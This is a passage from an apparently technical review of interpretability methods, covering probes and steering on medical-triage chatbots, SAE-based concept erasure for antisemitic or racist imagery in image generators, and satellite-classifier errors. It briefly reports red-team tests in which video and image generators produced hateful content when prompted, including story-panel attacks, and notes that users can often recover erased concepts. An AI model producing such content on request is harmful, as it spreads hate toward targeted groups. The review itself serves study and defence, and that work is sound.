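Basu and colleagues looked inside two small models for signs of the hazards the models failed to flag. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of 144 hazards, while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, flagged 51 of the 144. It has a concept bottleneck, a layer that scores 33,732 named concepts for each message and lets a user overwrite any of the scores. If named concepts made errors easy to correct, Steerling-8B should have been easier to correct than Qwen.

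The researchers tried four kinds of intervention. On Steerling-8B, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. On Qwen, they boosted features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 14, and added one direction to the residual stream at layer 22 and another at layer 23. Each direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. They call the layer-22 intervention activation patching, but it is steering, because they did not copy activations from a matched message.

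| Model and intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts raised to a high level typical of detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard features from the SAE, at normal or double strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
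| Qwen: random features from the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer-22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer-22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: layer-23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer-23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

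The Steerling-8B rows cover only the cases that a physician wrote. Changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, and silencing the hazard concepts corrected nearly as many misses as raising them. The interventions seem to have disturbed the model's answers without conveying any information about hazards. More than 99.9% of the concept scores in the model's bottleneck were below 0.01, and the hazard concepts scored almost the same for detected hazards as for missed ones. Most of the model's computation evidently bypassed the bottleneck, which may explain why the interventions had these effects.

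The zeros for the SAE are harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but even random directions at strength 1 changed some of the model's answers. They also trained the SAE on only 62,662 token activations, so its imperfect reconstruction alone should have altered the residual stream. A software fault that kept the change from reaching the model would produce the same zeros, and the paper describes no check to rule this out. The result is therefore weak evidence against steering with SAE features in general.

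The directions did help at high strength. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction gained 10 cases, while a random direction lost 6, though the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They also calculated the directions from the same cases they tested them on, so the benefit may be smaller for new patients. The reported corrections and losses cover only the hazards. A direction that makes every reply more urgent would score well on this measure while alarming many of the 256 people whose messages were harmless.

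### Is the knowledge-action gap real?

Basu and colleagues call the contrast between the probe and the replies a 53-point "knowledge-action gap". This figure compares an AUROC with a hit rate (Qwen's sensitivity), but other figures in the paper allow a fair comparison.

The probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

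The count for the model's replies also needs correcting. The researchers' software searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt described a care coordinator passing on a patient's message, so the model often replied in the third person, with advice such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider, which the software missed. A refined version of the software raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, or 105 of 144 hazards. The gap on Qwen is therefore between 24 hazards (129 − 105), or 17 percentage points, and 39 hazards, or 27 points. On Steerling-8B, the refined version found 11 more hazards and 7 more false alarms.

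This correction also matters for the steering results. If the refined software kept all 65 original detections, 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were not missed. In some of the 19 corrections, then, steering may only have changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues argue that the fault affected steered and unsteered replies equally, so it did not bias the comparison. A critic could doubt that equal treatment is enough, because the software would still count such a change of wording as a correction.

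The source of the cases is another concern. The physician supplied 132 hazards and 68 harmless cases, and the real messages supplied 12 and 188. The earlier estimate for a probe that knew only the source comes from counting the hazard–harmless pairs it would rank correctly, with ties counting half:

(132 × 188 + ½ × (132 × 68 + 12 × 188)) / (144 × 256) ≈ 0.83

The appendix gives the probe's AUROC for each layer but not for each source, though the pooled figure still limits how much the source can explain. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 660 of the 36,864 pairs wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 of all the pairs. Even if every wrongly ranked pair were among these, the probe would have ranked 93% of them correctly. A probe that detected only the source would get 50%, so this one detected something more. For pairs of real messages, the same calculation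 guarantees only 71%, and 12 real hazards are too few to establish much about actual patients.

A stronger objection is that the probe may have detected little more than vocabulary. Its AUROC was 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has barely begun to process the message, and rose only to 0.98 by layer 23. Words like "overdose" or "swelling" might account for much of that performance. The probe also learned from labelled examples what the physicians counted as a hazard, whereas Qwen had only a short instruction. Of the physician's 132 hazards, 21 concerned privacy and 16 taking prescribed medicines, and a model could reasonably leave both out of an urgent warning.

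A better test would change one detail of the message and keep the rest fixed. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used this design on an AI model that plans a car's path. The researchers compared simulated road scenes that were identical except for the presence of an obstacle. A probe reliably distinguished the two versions, yet in every scene with the obstacle 8–12 metres away, the planned path still ran into the obstacle's space. Most plans for obstacles at 8 metres included braking, but too late. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned speed far more than blanking the camera image did, which suggests the model was relying on that record more than on the image. An engineer could run the same test on a patient's message by changing only "within seconds" to "over several hours".

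Even a real gap may be hard to close by steering. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that the small model Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe recognised this type of failure with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type. None of the 29 steering set-ups improved the answers. About 88% of the failure direction overlapped with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12 points. Liu concludes that the failure signal is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer questions. Asking the model each question ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points on new questions. The probe could still be useful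 as a monitor for deciding when to withhold an answer.

### Inside the multiple-choice format

If the answer format changes the advice, the effect should be visible somewhere in the network. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two of Google's Gemma 3 models and in Qwen3-8B, using the same 60 vignettes. They compared the same patient message with and without the multiple-choice instructions after it.

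Answering in free text instead of choosing a letter improved the smaller Gemma's accuracy by 17 points, but lowered the larger Gemma's by 10 and Qwen's by 7, though the Qwen difference could easily be chance. In all 14 cases that the smaller Gemma got right only in free text, it had chosen B when the correct answer was C. A bias toward the letter B doesn't fully explain these errors. When the researchers shuffled which advice went with which letter, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, but it kept choosing similar advice under different letters.

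Researchers trained probes to detect whether a vignette's acceptable levels of care included emergency care. The probes' AUROC was 0.95–1.00 in both formats on activations from the patient's message. At the last token before the answer, it fell to about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, to 0.80–0.84 in the larger one, and to chance in Qwen. Three SAE features that responded to medical content in the message were inactive at that last token. An Anthropic natural-language autoencoder for the larger Gemma described the activations there as mainly about the multiple-choice question, with the medical content secondary.

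From this, Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear where the model selects its answer rather than where it reads the case. Part of this was certain in advance, because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones. Instructions that come after the message therefore can't change how the model represents it. The finding about the last token is more informative, but the urgency signal weakened there by about as much in free text, so the weakening can't by itself explain why the two formats gave different answers.

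The probes also made an easier distinction than the one ChatGPT Health got wrong. Of the 28 vignettes that counted as emergencies, 24 were borderline cases for which C was also acceptable. A high AUROC therefore shows that a model's activations separate fairly urgent cases from less urgent ones, but they may not separate a patient who must go to hospital now from one who can wait a day. Four clear emergencies are too few to train a reliable probe for that distinction.

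The experiment also didn't establish what causes the format effect. When the researchers removed or added features aligned with the difference between the formats, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. They plan to copy activations at the last token between matched runs, which would be a much better test.

### Four possible causes and how to separate them

When a chatbot appears to have falsely reassured a patient, the first step is to read the complete reply and check whether the advice was actually bad. If it was, at least four different faults could have caused it, and each needs a different fix.

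The model may have failed to recognise the danger, or it may have recognised it but not acted on it, as the asthma answer suggests. A study of cancer care, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), gives a rough idea of how often the second failure happens. In 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but made a different final decision. An automatic scorer counted these mentions, so the figures may include cases where the model considered the correct step and deliberately rejected it.

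Another possible cause is deference to the patient's framing, which training on user ratings, as with GPT-4o, may encourage. Steering may work better against deference than it does for medical reasoning. Liu cites earlier work that successfully steered models along directions for refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, and Liu's own refusal test worked. None of the triage experiments described here tried a sycophancy direction, so the idea is promising but lacks medical evidence. Simple deference would also not produce the pattern in ChatGPT Health's borderline cases, where 19 shifts were towards more urgent care and 21 towards less.

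Finally, the patient's message may leave out the fact that makes the case urgent. In the free-text experiment with patient-style messages, 60% of the replies made emergency care conditional on something the patient hadn't yet checked or reported, and 37% asked at least one question. The test ended before the patient could answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that a test of a single reply can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient reveals more.

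In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) built a test for this from 4,041 records of emergency department visits. One language model plays the clinician and starts with only what staff knew when the patient arrived. Another plays the patient and reveals further facts from the record when asked. A checking step ties each fact to an entry in the record, so the researchers can see which questions changed the assessment. Models that were better at getting information from the patient were not consistently better at judging urgency from it. A chatbot could therefore do well on case descriptions that include all the relevant facts, yet miss an emergency because it never asked when a patient's headache began.

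Comparing the model's scores on four versions of one message can narrow down the cause before anyone examines the network's internals. In the earlier headache example, the score was the model's preference for "seek emergency care" over "wait". A sudden headache scored 3.0 after a quiet evening and −1.0 after a stressful week. Suppose that a headache that came on gradually scores −2.0 after the quiet evening and −3.0 after the stressful week (these numbers are also invented).

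| | Quiet evening | Stressful week | Effect of mentioning stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden headache | 3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Gradual headache | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Effect of sudden onset | +5.0 | +2.0 | |

Sudden onset raises the score in both columns, so the model responds to the danger sign, but mentioning stress reduces that effect from 5.0 to 2.0. The engineer should therefore look for a place in the model where "stressful week" interferes with "within seconds". If sudden onset had made almost no difference in either column, the model would more likely be failing to recognise the sign. If stress had lowered both scores by the same amount, the model might be treating it as ordinary evidence of a harmless headache, or just going along with the patient's explanation.

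The table below gives tests for each cause. The internal tests assume that the engineer has a similar message that the model handles correctly.

| Possible cause | Test from outside | Test inside the model | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger not recognised | Restate the same symptom in plain medical terms | Probe matched messages with and without the symptom, then patch in the symptom's activations from the plainer wording | The probe fails on the original wording, and the patch restores the warning |
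| Recognised but not acted on | Ask for the probability of an emergency separately, then state how much worse a miss is than a needless referral | Run the probe on the messages that failed, then patch the last token before the answer in later layers | The probe succeeds, patching the symptom changes little, and patching the last token restores the warning |
| Deference to the patient's framing | Remove the patient's reassuring remark, then try an alarming one | Find a sycophancy direction from non-medical conversations and remove it | The warning returns in cases with a reassuring remark, and advice in neutral cases stays the same |
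| Missing information | Add the missing fact, or let the chatbot ask for it | Patch in the activations of the added fact from the fuller message | The warning appears as soon as the fact is available, with no change to the model's weights |

These results won't always be clear. A weak representation of danger can look like a failure to recognise it or a failure to act on it, depending on how sensitive the probe is. Two causes can also combine, as when a patient doesn't mention that the symptoms came on suddenly and then blames them on stress. Patching can show how much each cause contributes in a particular conversation.

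Nobody outside OpenAI can run the internal tests on ChatGPT Health, because the company has not published the weights. According to Yamin and colleagues, the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is also no longer publicly available. The asthma vignette without measurements is a good starting point for work on open models, because all six models in the format experiment tended to answer it with C. Researchers would first need more physicians to agree on the right answer. They would then need dozens of matched variants, including some that describe patients whose breathing is getting worse and some that describe patients who are recovering. They could then test whether a model's activations separate the two groups, and whether the model uses that difference when it chooses between an appointment tomorrow and the emergency department.

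## An image or video generator that produces racist or antisemitic pictures

In ARI's second example, a video generator adds antisemitic or racist imagery that nobody asked for. In most documented cases, however, somebody wanted the offensive result.

In *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, Richards (2025) reported for the watchdog Media Matters that TikTok users were spreading racist and antisemitic clips that seemed to come from Veo 3, Google's video generator. Much of the material used images of monkeys to promote stereotypes about Black people. Calcalist, an Israeli business news site, described another clip, in which a prisoner in a Nazi death camp jokes in front of a smoking chimney. Some of these videos had millions of views.

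In October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, gave 50 hateful prompts to Veo 3, Hedra's Character-3 and two versions of OpenAI's Sora. According to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*, the tools produced a video at least 40% of the time. OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) lists a December Guardian report on anti-immigrant clips. OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026) describes viral cartoons with fruit and vegetable characters. In November, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Dupré, 2026) described a test with a new Instagram account. The first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views.

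*OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, by the campaign group Ekō, found that the Sora 2 app recommended antisemitic and racist videos to teenage test accounts within minutes. However, a recommendation system chose those videos, and the generator had only made what other users wanted.

These cases show that generators can draw hateful pictures, but none gives a rate for innocent prompts. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman found historical antisemitic tropes in modern AI systems, which makes an unrequested caricature plausible. The nearest figure comes from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures without explicitly asking for them. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) ran these prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image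 generator from 2022. On average, four automatic classifiers flagged about 25% of the pictures. This figure covers several kinds of unsafe content and the prompts are risky, so the rate of hateful pictures for ordinary lesson material should be much lower.

### Following one picture back through the generator

Suppose a teacher asks an image generator for a cartoon about how a bank works, and it draws the banker as an antisemitic caricature with an exaggerated nose and a fistful of coins. An engineer confirms that no other software rewrote the prompt, then reruns it with 200 random seeds. Six of the pictures contain the caricature.

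The text encoder turned the prompt into the same vectors in every rerun, so it can't explain why these six seeds failed and the other 194 didn't. It may still explain why the failure rate is 3% and not zero, if its vector for "banker" encodes the stereotype.

To check this, the engineer can examine the text encoder layer by layer. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) cites work by Toker and colleagues, who generated pictures from the vectors of intermediate layers. If caricatures appeared only with vectors from the last few layers, those layers would probably be adding the association. However, the denoiser never received intermediate vectors during training, so an odd picture from an early layer may mean very little.

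Cross-attention maps tie words to regions of the picture. In a cross-attention layer, every patch of the picture draws on the words of the prompt in certain proportions:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q holds a vector for each patch, K holds a vector for each token, d is the length of these vectors, and the softmax function makes each patch's weights add up to 1. On a 16 × 16 grid, each word gets a map of 256 weights. If the patches around the nose have large weights for "banker", the engineer should examine that word first. But a weight shows only which word a patch took information from, and that information could have been about the banker's suit rather than the nose.

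An intervention gives better evidence. In causal tracing, which works like activation patching, researchers change what one part of the generator receives and see whether the picture changes. Cywiński and Deja cite work in which changing the text input to a few cross-attention layers consistently altered styles, objects or facts. The engineer could give three layers the words "bank clerk", leave "banker" in the others, and rerun the six failing seeds. If this removes the caricatures and the same swap in three other layers does not, the stereotype probably enters through the first three.

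The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks its representation of the picture and then expands it again. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. One cross-attention block in the shrinking half controls the overall composition, and two in the expanding half add structural details and refine colour and style.

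In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of the larger model SDXL to follow the same feature through the whole process. Activity related to a concept moved from the earliest block towards later ones as the picture took shape. An engineer who examined only one block at one step could therefore miss the caricature.

This SAE left about 40% of the variance unexplained, and a rare symbol could easily be in that part. Also, when Lei and Yao repeated the search for a concept's ten strongest features with different seeds, only about seven of the ten stayed the same on average (a Jaccard overlap of 0.525). This variation makes the relevant features harder to identify when only six seeds in 200 fail.

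The image decoder is the least likely source, because in Stable Diffusion it never receives the prompt. But the engineer can use it to decode the model's estimate of the finished picture after every step and see when the nose and the coins appear. If both are recognisable by step 15, the search can start with the first 15 steps.

The training data is the last place to look and the hardest to search. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), a guide to auditing datasets, described counting images with known hateful symbols as "not yet possible by automated methods" because it requires a classifier for such symbols. Current models could probably do much of this. But the guide warns that offensiveness often depends on cultural context, and a search for symbols would miss the picture of the banker, which contains none.

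A better start would be to collect the training images whose captions mention a banker and have people look at a sample. If 30 out of 1,000 were caricatures, the engineer would have a likely cause of the 3% failure rate. Influence functions could then rank the suspicious images. Training a copy without them would test the explanation directly, but this would be too expensive for a large generator. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) also points out that filtering a large dataset can affect the model's performance in unforeseen ways.

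### Erasing a concept with a sparse autoencoder

Because retraining is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to erase a concept from a trained generator. Several methods use an SAE to find the concept.

SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method, puts an SAE between two blocks of the denoiser. They trained it on pictures from 81,600 simple prompts covering 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. Each denoising step yields a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each, so one picture with 50 steps gives 12,800 training examples, and the whole set gives about a billion. To find the features for a concept, they compare each feature's share of the total activity in pictures with and without it:

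score_i = μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

where μ_i is the average activation of feature i at one denoising step. If a feature accounts for 6% of all activity in pictures of bears and 0.1% elsewhere, it scores 0.059. While the generator runs, SAeUron multiplies the high-scoring features by a negative number wherever they exceed their usual level. This pushes the picture away from the concept.

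An SAE often spreads one concept over several features, which makes the concept harder to erase. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) uses labels from the prompts to assign each concept to one feature. During training, it adds a penalty of −log σ(v) for each concept in the prompt, where v is the activation of the concept's assigned feature before the SAE discards weaker activations. The penalty is large when v is low, so training concentrates the concept in that feature. The engineer can then erase the concept by changing one number per patch.

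Both methods leave the SAE attached to the generator, and anyone with the weights can detach it. Two newer methods use the SAE only to guide further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, published in August, select features that are strong throughout denoising when the prompt contains the concept, but not when the same prompt omits it. They then adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce

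loss = average of (chosen features)² + λ × average of (change in other features)²

The first term suppresses the concept, and the second keeps everything else close to the original model. A larger λ protects other content more but may weaken the erasure.

Concept Acupuncturist, from October, changes only one block. Xiahou and colleagues score the features of four publicly available SAEs on 50 prompts per concept, and choose the block with the highest-scoring feature. They calculate what this block's output would be with the concept's features reversed, and train the block to produce that output. Training on stored inputs and outputs, instead of generating a picture each time, cuts the training time by 46%.

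| Method | Concept to erase | How often a classifier no longer finds it | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 20 objects, one at a time | 87% of pictures | Classifiers recognise other objects in 86% and styles in 74% |
| SAEmnesia | The same objects | 95% | 91% and 88% |
| PEAK | Snoopy | 100%, up from 5% | Recognition of other concepts rises from 94% to 95% |
| PEAK | Van Gogh's style | 86%, up from 5% | Rises from 80% to 82% |
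| Concept Acupuncturist, one denoising step | Nudity | 94%, up from 7% | The whole person sometimes disappears |
| Concept Acupuncturist, one denoising step | Van Gogh's style | 96%, up from 58% | The main subject sometimes changes |
| Concept Acupuncturist, one denoising step | Church | 84%, up from 2% | Image quality comparable to other methods |
| Concept Acupuncturist, one denoising step | Parachute | 46%, up from 2% | Image quality comparable to other methods |

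On the 4,703 I2P prompts, PEAK also reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in the generated pictures from 582 to 6. STEREO, an earlier method that doesn't use an SAE, also reached 6, so this result alone doesn't show that an SAE is necessary. PEAK's advantage over STEREO was that it damaged ordinary pictures less.

A classifier can also count a ruined picture as a success. When Xiahou and colleagues ran SAeUron on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it erased the four concepts in 97% of pictures, slightly more than their own method, Concept Acupuncturist. But SAeUron's pictures scored 267 on FID, a standard measure of distance from normal pictures (lower is better), against 82 for Concept Acupuncturist. In another test, an older method called ESD apparently removed the parachute from 83% of pictures, but when the researchers looked at them, they found dense, abstract and cartoonish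 images.

Even after a successful erasure, users can often recover the concept.

### Finding without steering

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, June 2026) shares three authors with SAEmnesia and includes that method in its critique. The paper confirms that SAEs are good at finding objects. When the researchers marked the patches where an object's features were active, the marks followed the object closely, and more closely as denoising went on.

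The negative multiplier causes the trouble. At a typical strength, SAeUron pushed about 28% of activation values outside their normal range, and vectors that are usually about 100 long reached a length of 1,000. The later blocks then process values unlike those in training, and often produce a grey blob or a patch of flat colour. An automatic judge found such artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without any erasure. In a smaller sample of SAEmnesia's pictures, a majority of human judges saw artefacts in 91%, while the automatic judge found them in 40%.

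The alternative in *Look But Don't Touch* uses the SAE only as a detector:

1. Mark every patch where a feature for the concept is more active than its average.
2. Mark the neighbouring patches too.
3. Replace the vector of each marked patch with one from a randomly chosen unmarked patch in the same picture.

A horse in a field, for example, is overwritten with pieces of the field. The replacement vectors come from the generator, so they stay within the normal range. The share of pictures with artefacts fell to about 16% for both methods. When human judges assessed SAEmnesia's pictures, the share fell from 91% to 10%. In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the new picture in 885 of the 927 cases where they had a preference, but they called both pictures bad in another 231.

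The replacement erased objects almost as often as steering did. With SAeUron it succeeded 85% of the time and steering 87%, and with SAEmnesia the rates were 91% and 95%. When the neighbours weren't marked, the replacement's success rate with SAeUron dropped to 49%. The method can't make up for a poor detector or a poor choice of layer. With an SAE for SDXL-Turbo, both steering and replacement removed the object in only about 14% of pictures.

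SAEs are not clearly better than other tools at erasure. SalUn, an older method that adjusts selected weights, averaged 94.3% across the benchmark's three measures, compared with 93.5% for SAEmnesia with patch replacement and 95.3% for the best SAE combination. The stronger reason to use an SAE is that an engineer can see which parts of the picture it will change.

Patch replacement would not help much with the bank cartoon. It worked well for birds and bears, but the artefact rate for "Humans" stayed at 31%. Even without artefacts, the result would be an empty counter, and the teacher needs an ordinary banker. Concept Acupuncturist has a similar problem when it deletes a whole person to remove nudity. Xiahou and colleagues explain that their method suppresses features without specifying a replacement, whereas some older methods steer towards a chosen alternative, such as a clothed person.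 The engineer would want to replace the banker's caricatured face with an ordinary one.

### Offence without an offensive feature

Xiahou and colleagues removed nudity by suppressing a single feature, but they could not remove churches by suppressing any one of the five most active features. A church has several visual elements, which may be spread over many features. A stereotype is even harder to remove, because each of its parts can be harmless on its own.

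The SAeUron score can select features that are harmless on their own. Suppose the SAE has a feature for large noses and another for coins, each with an average activation of 1 in the caricatures, while all other features together add up to 8. Each of the two then accounts for 1/10 of the activity. If the engineer compares the caricatures with bank cartoons that contain no large noses or coins, both features score 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, and the method suppresses both. The generator will then be worse at drawing money for a lesson about banks, and it may change the faces of people who have large noses.

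A more careful engineer might choose comparison pictures in which a clown has the large nose and the coins lie in a shop till. Each feature then accounts for 1/10 of the activity in both sets and scores zero, so the method finds nothing to suppress. The antisemitism lies in how the elements combine, so the engineer needs a feature for that combination. An SAE might learn one if the caricature were common in its training pictures, but most of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed rare features.

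The way researchers train these SAEs adds to the difficulty. Cywiński and Deja treat each patch as a separate example and discard its position. Earlier layers have already mixed the patches, so a patch's vector can contain information about the rest of the picture, but the training doesn't reward the SAE for representing how two regions relate.

Some real examples, such as the fruit and vegetable cartoons on TikTok, spread racist stereotypes without showing a human being like the banker. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested current image generators by requesting hateful pictures with animal characters, and 88% of the requests produced one. The most restrictive model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, produced one for 67% of the text-only requests. A feature for a particular group of people might never activate in such a picture.

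A sequence of pictures can tell a hateful story even when each panel looks harmless. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) asked five models for such sequences, and they completed 4,717 of 4,950 attempts (95%). GPT Image 2 completed 99%, and newer models were more likely to complete them than their predecessors. Even a perfect detector of hateful pictures would let every panel through if it checked them separately, because the meaning depends on their order.

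A recognisable symbol is easier to find but may be wrong to erase. A swastika doesn't belong in a cartoon about sharing toys, but a lesson on Nazi Germany may need one, and the symbol has a much older religious meaning in Hinduism and Buddhism. Methods like PEAK change the weights, so they would remove the swastika from all of these pictures. Google's 2024 correction to Gemini similarly failed on historical scenes.

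There are also many hateful symbols, and erasing one can interfere with erasing another. SAEmnesia was 28.4% more accurate than its predecessor, SAeUron, at removing nine objects in sequence. In Concept Acupuncturist, churches and parachutes share a block. Erasing both lowered the success rate for churches from 80% to 64% and made the pictures of other objects worse.

SP-Guard, Yu and Moon's method, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't change the generator's weights. During the first denoising steps, it compares how the prompt changes the generator's predictions with how the name of an unsafe concept changes them. The closer the match, the more strongly it steers the picture away from that concept, and it steers only the regions that seem affected. It lowered the share of flagged pictures on the I2P benchmark from 25% to 11%. It might catch the caricature, since it compares the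 generator's predictions and not the words of the prompt. But "how a bank works" may match "antisemitism" only weakly, in which case the steering would also be weak.

Erasure also often removes harmless content along with the harmful part, a problem Han and Li used reinforcement learning to address. Their reward combines a pornography classifier's score with a measure of how well the picture fits a cleaned-up caption. To adapt this to antisemitism, an engineer would need a classifier that can tell a caricature from a portrait and propaganda from a lesson about propaganda. Any mistakes in that classifier would affect the training.

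### What the benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | What it contains | What erasure studies measure | What the bank cartoon also requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 20 objects and 50 artistic styles | Whether classifiers miss the erased object and still recognise the rest | Harmless elements that become offensive together |
| I2P | 4,703 prompts that risk inappropriate pictures | Mostly exposed body parts | A count of hateful pictures |
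| EvalIGMU | Nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes | Whether a classifier still finds the concept | Any racist or antisemitic concept |

The main results for the SAE methods concern nudity, objects and artistic styles. Jiang and colleagues also looked at features related to violence, but reported no removal rate for them. Yu and Moon note that many methods report results for just one unsafe concept or handle each category separately, which limits what readers can conclude about a generator with several problems.

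Researchers probably chose these tests because software can count parachutes in thousands of pictures and nobody disputes what a parachute is. But a good score shows only that a method can remove something a classifier recognises by its appearance. It is weak evidence that the method would remove the stereotype from the bank cartoon while keeping the banker.

The engineer could build a small test with four sets of prompts. The first would repeat, with new seeds, the lesson prompts that sometimes led to the caricature. The second would ask for the separate elements, including bankers, coins, people with large noses and Jewish families in everyday scenes, which the generator should draw as well as before. The third would cover the history of antisemitic propaganda, to check whether the generator can still produce legitimate teaching material. The fourth would cover related stereotypes that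 the engineer didn't use in the search, because a repair may remove the greedy banker and leave a caricatured moneylender.

People, including Jewish raters and history teachers, should judge these pictures, because classifiers and human viewers already disagree widely on simple concepts. The raters should see the prompt as well as the picture. The test also needs enough pictures. If none of 300 pictures contained a caricature, the engineer could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

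### How much carries over to video

All the erasure experiments above used still pictures, mostly from U-Nets. Jiang and colleagues also applied PEAK to FLUX, an image generator whose denoiser is a transformer. Many video generators use transformers too, so this is modestly encouraging for video. Attention maps, patching and SAEs can in principle work on any denoiser whose activations an engineer can read.

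Video has far more of these activations. If a compressed clip has 30 frames with a 16 × 16 grid each, one denoising step gives 7,680 vectors instead of the 256 for a single image. Patch replacement would need an extra rule, because the area where the object used to be would probably flicker if the software picked a random piece of background separately for every frame.

In a video, two harmless shots can also make a racist comparison when one follows the other, much like the panels in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*. A video model's attention relates patches across frames, so its activations may represent this connection, but an SAE trained on separate patches may not find it. The engineer could test for it by reversing the order of the two shots. The activation of a feature that represents the comparison should change, while features for the people and objects in the shots should mostly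 stay the same.

Sound adds another difficulty. In the death-camp clip that Calcalist described, the picture of a prisoner in front of a chimney could come from a serious film about the Holocaust, but the spoken joke makes the clip antisemitic. An SAE trained only on activations for the picture could miss the antisemitism completely. The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* quotes OpenAI as saying that its filters check several frames of a video together with a transcript of the audio. An internal investigation would also have to examine the words and pictures together.

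Google and OpenAI have not published the weights of Veo 3 or Sora 2, so outside researchers can't run these internal tests on the generators behind the best-known clips. They could start with an open video model such as Wan. A useful first experiment would be to take harmless lesson prompts, find the rare seeds that produce a stereotype, and swap activations between those runs and clean runs of the same prompt. This would show at which denoising step the two kinds of clip diverge, even if no labeled SAE feature matches the difference.

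## A satellite classifier that takes a military site for a civilian one

Suppose a classifier labels a satellite image of an army base as a factory. The engineer has confirmed that the list of classes includes "military facility" and that the image shows the right place. At least six causes could still explain the error, and each has its own test.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
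|---|---|---|
| Reliance on background | Put the same base in different surroundings, and a factory in the base's surroundings | The label follows the surroundings |
| Unfamiliar viewing angle or terrain | Compare error rates for images close to and far from the training images in angle or terrain | Errors rise with the distance |
| Too few labelled examples | Retrain with a quarter, half and all of the military examples | Errors are still falling when the examples run out |
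| Overlapping classes, because a site has both military and civilian uses | Ask analysts who haven't seen the label to classify the site, allowing two answers | They hesitate between the same classes |
| Old image, as reported for Minab | Classify pictures of the site from other dates | A recent picture gets the right label |
| Detail lost when software shrinks the image | Cut the original into tiles and classify each at full resolution | Some tiles get the military label |

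The site may also be deliberately disguised. Causes can combine, for example when the only available picture is old and the training set contains few bases of that type.

### Hiding the vehicle

The best measurements of reliance on background come from radar images of single vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from microwave echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The usual benchmark for recognising vehicles in such images is MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of this score depends on seeing the vehicle:

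1. Centre a square of fixed size on the vehicle in every image.
2. Train one network on whole images, one on images with the square blacked out, and one on images with everything outside the square blacked out.
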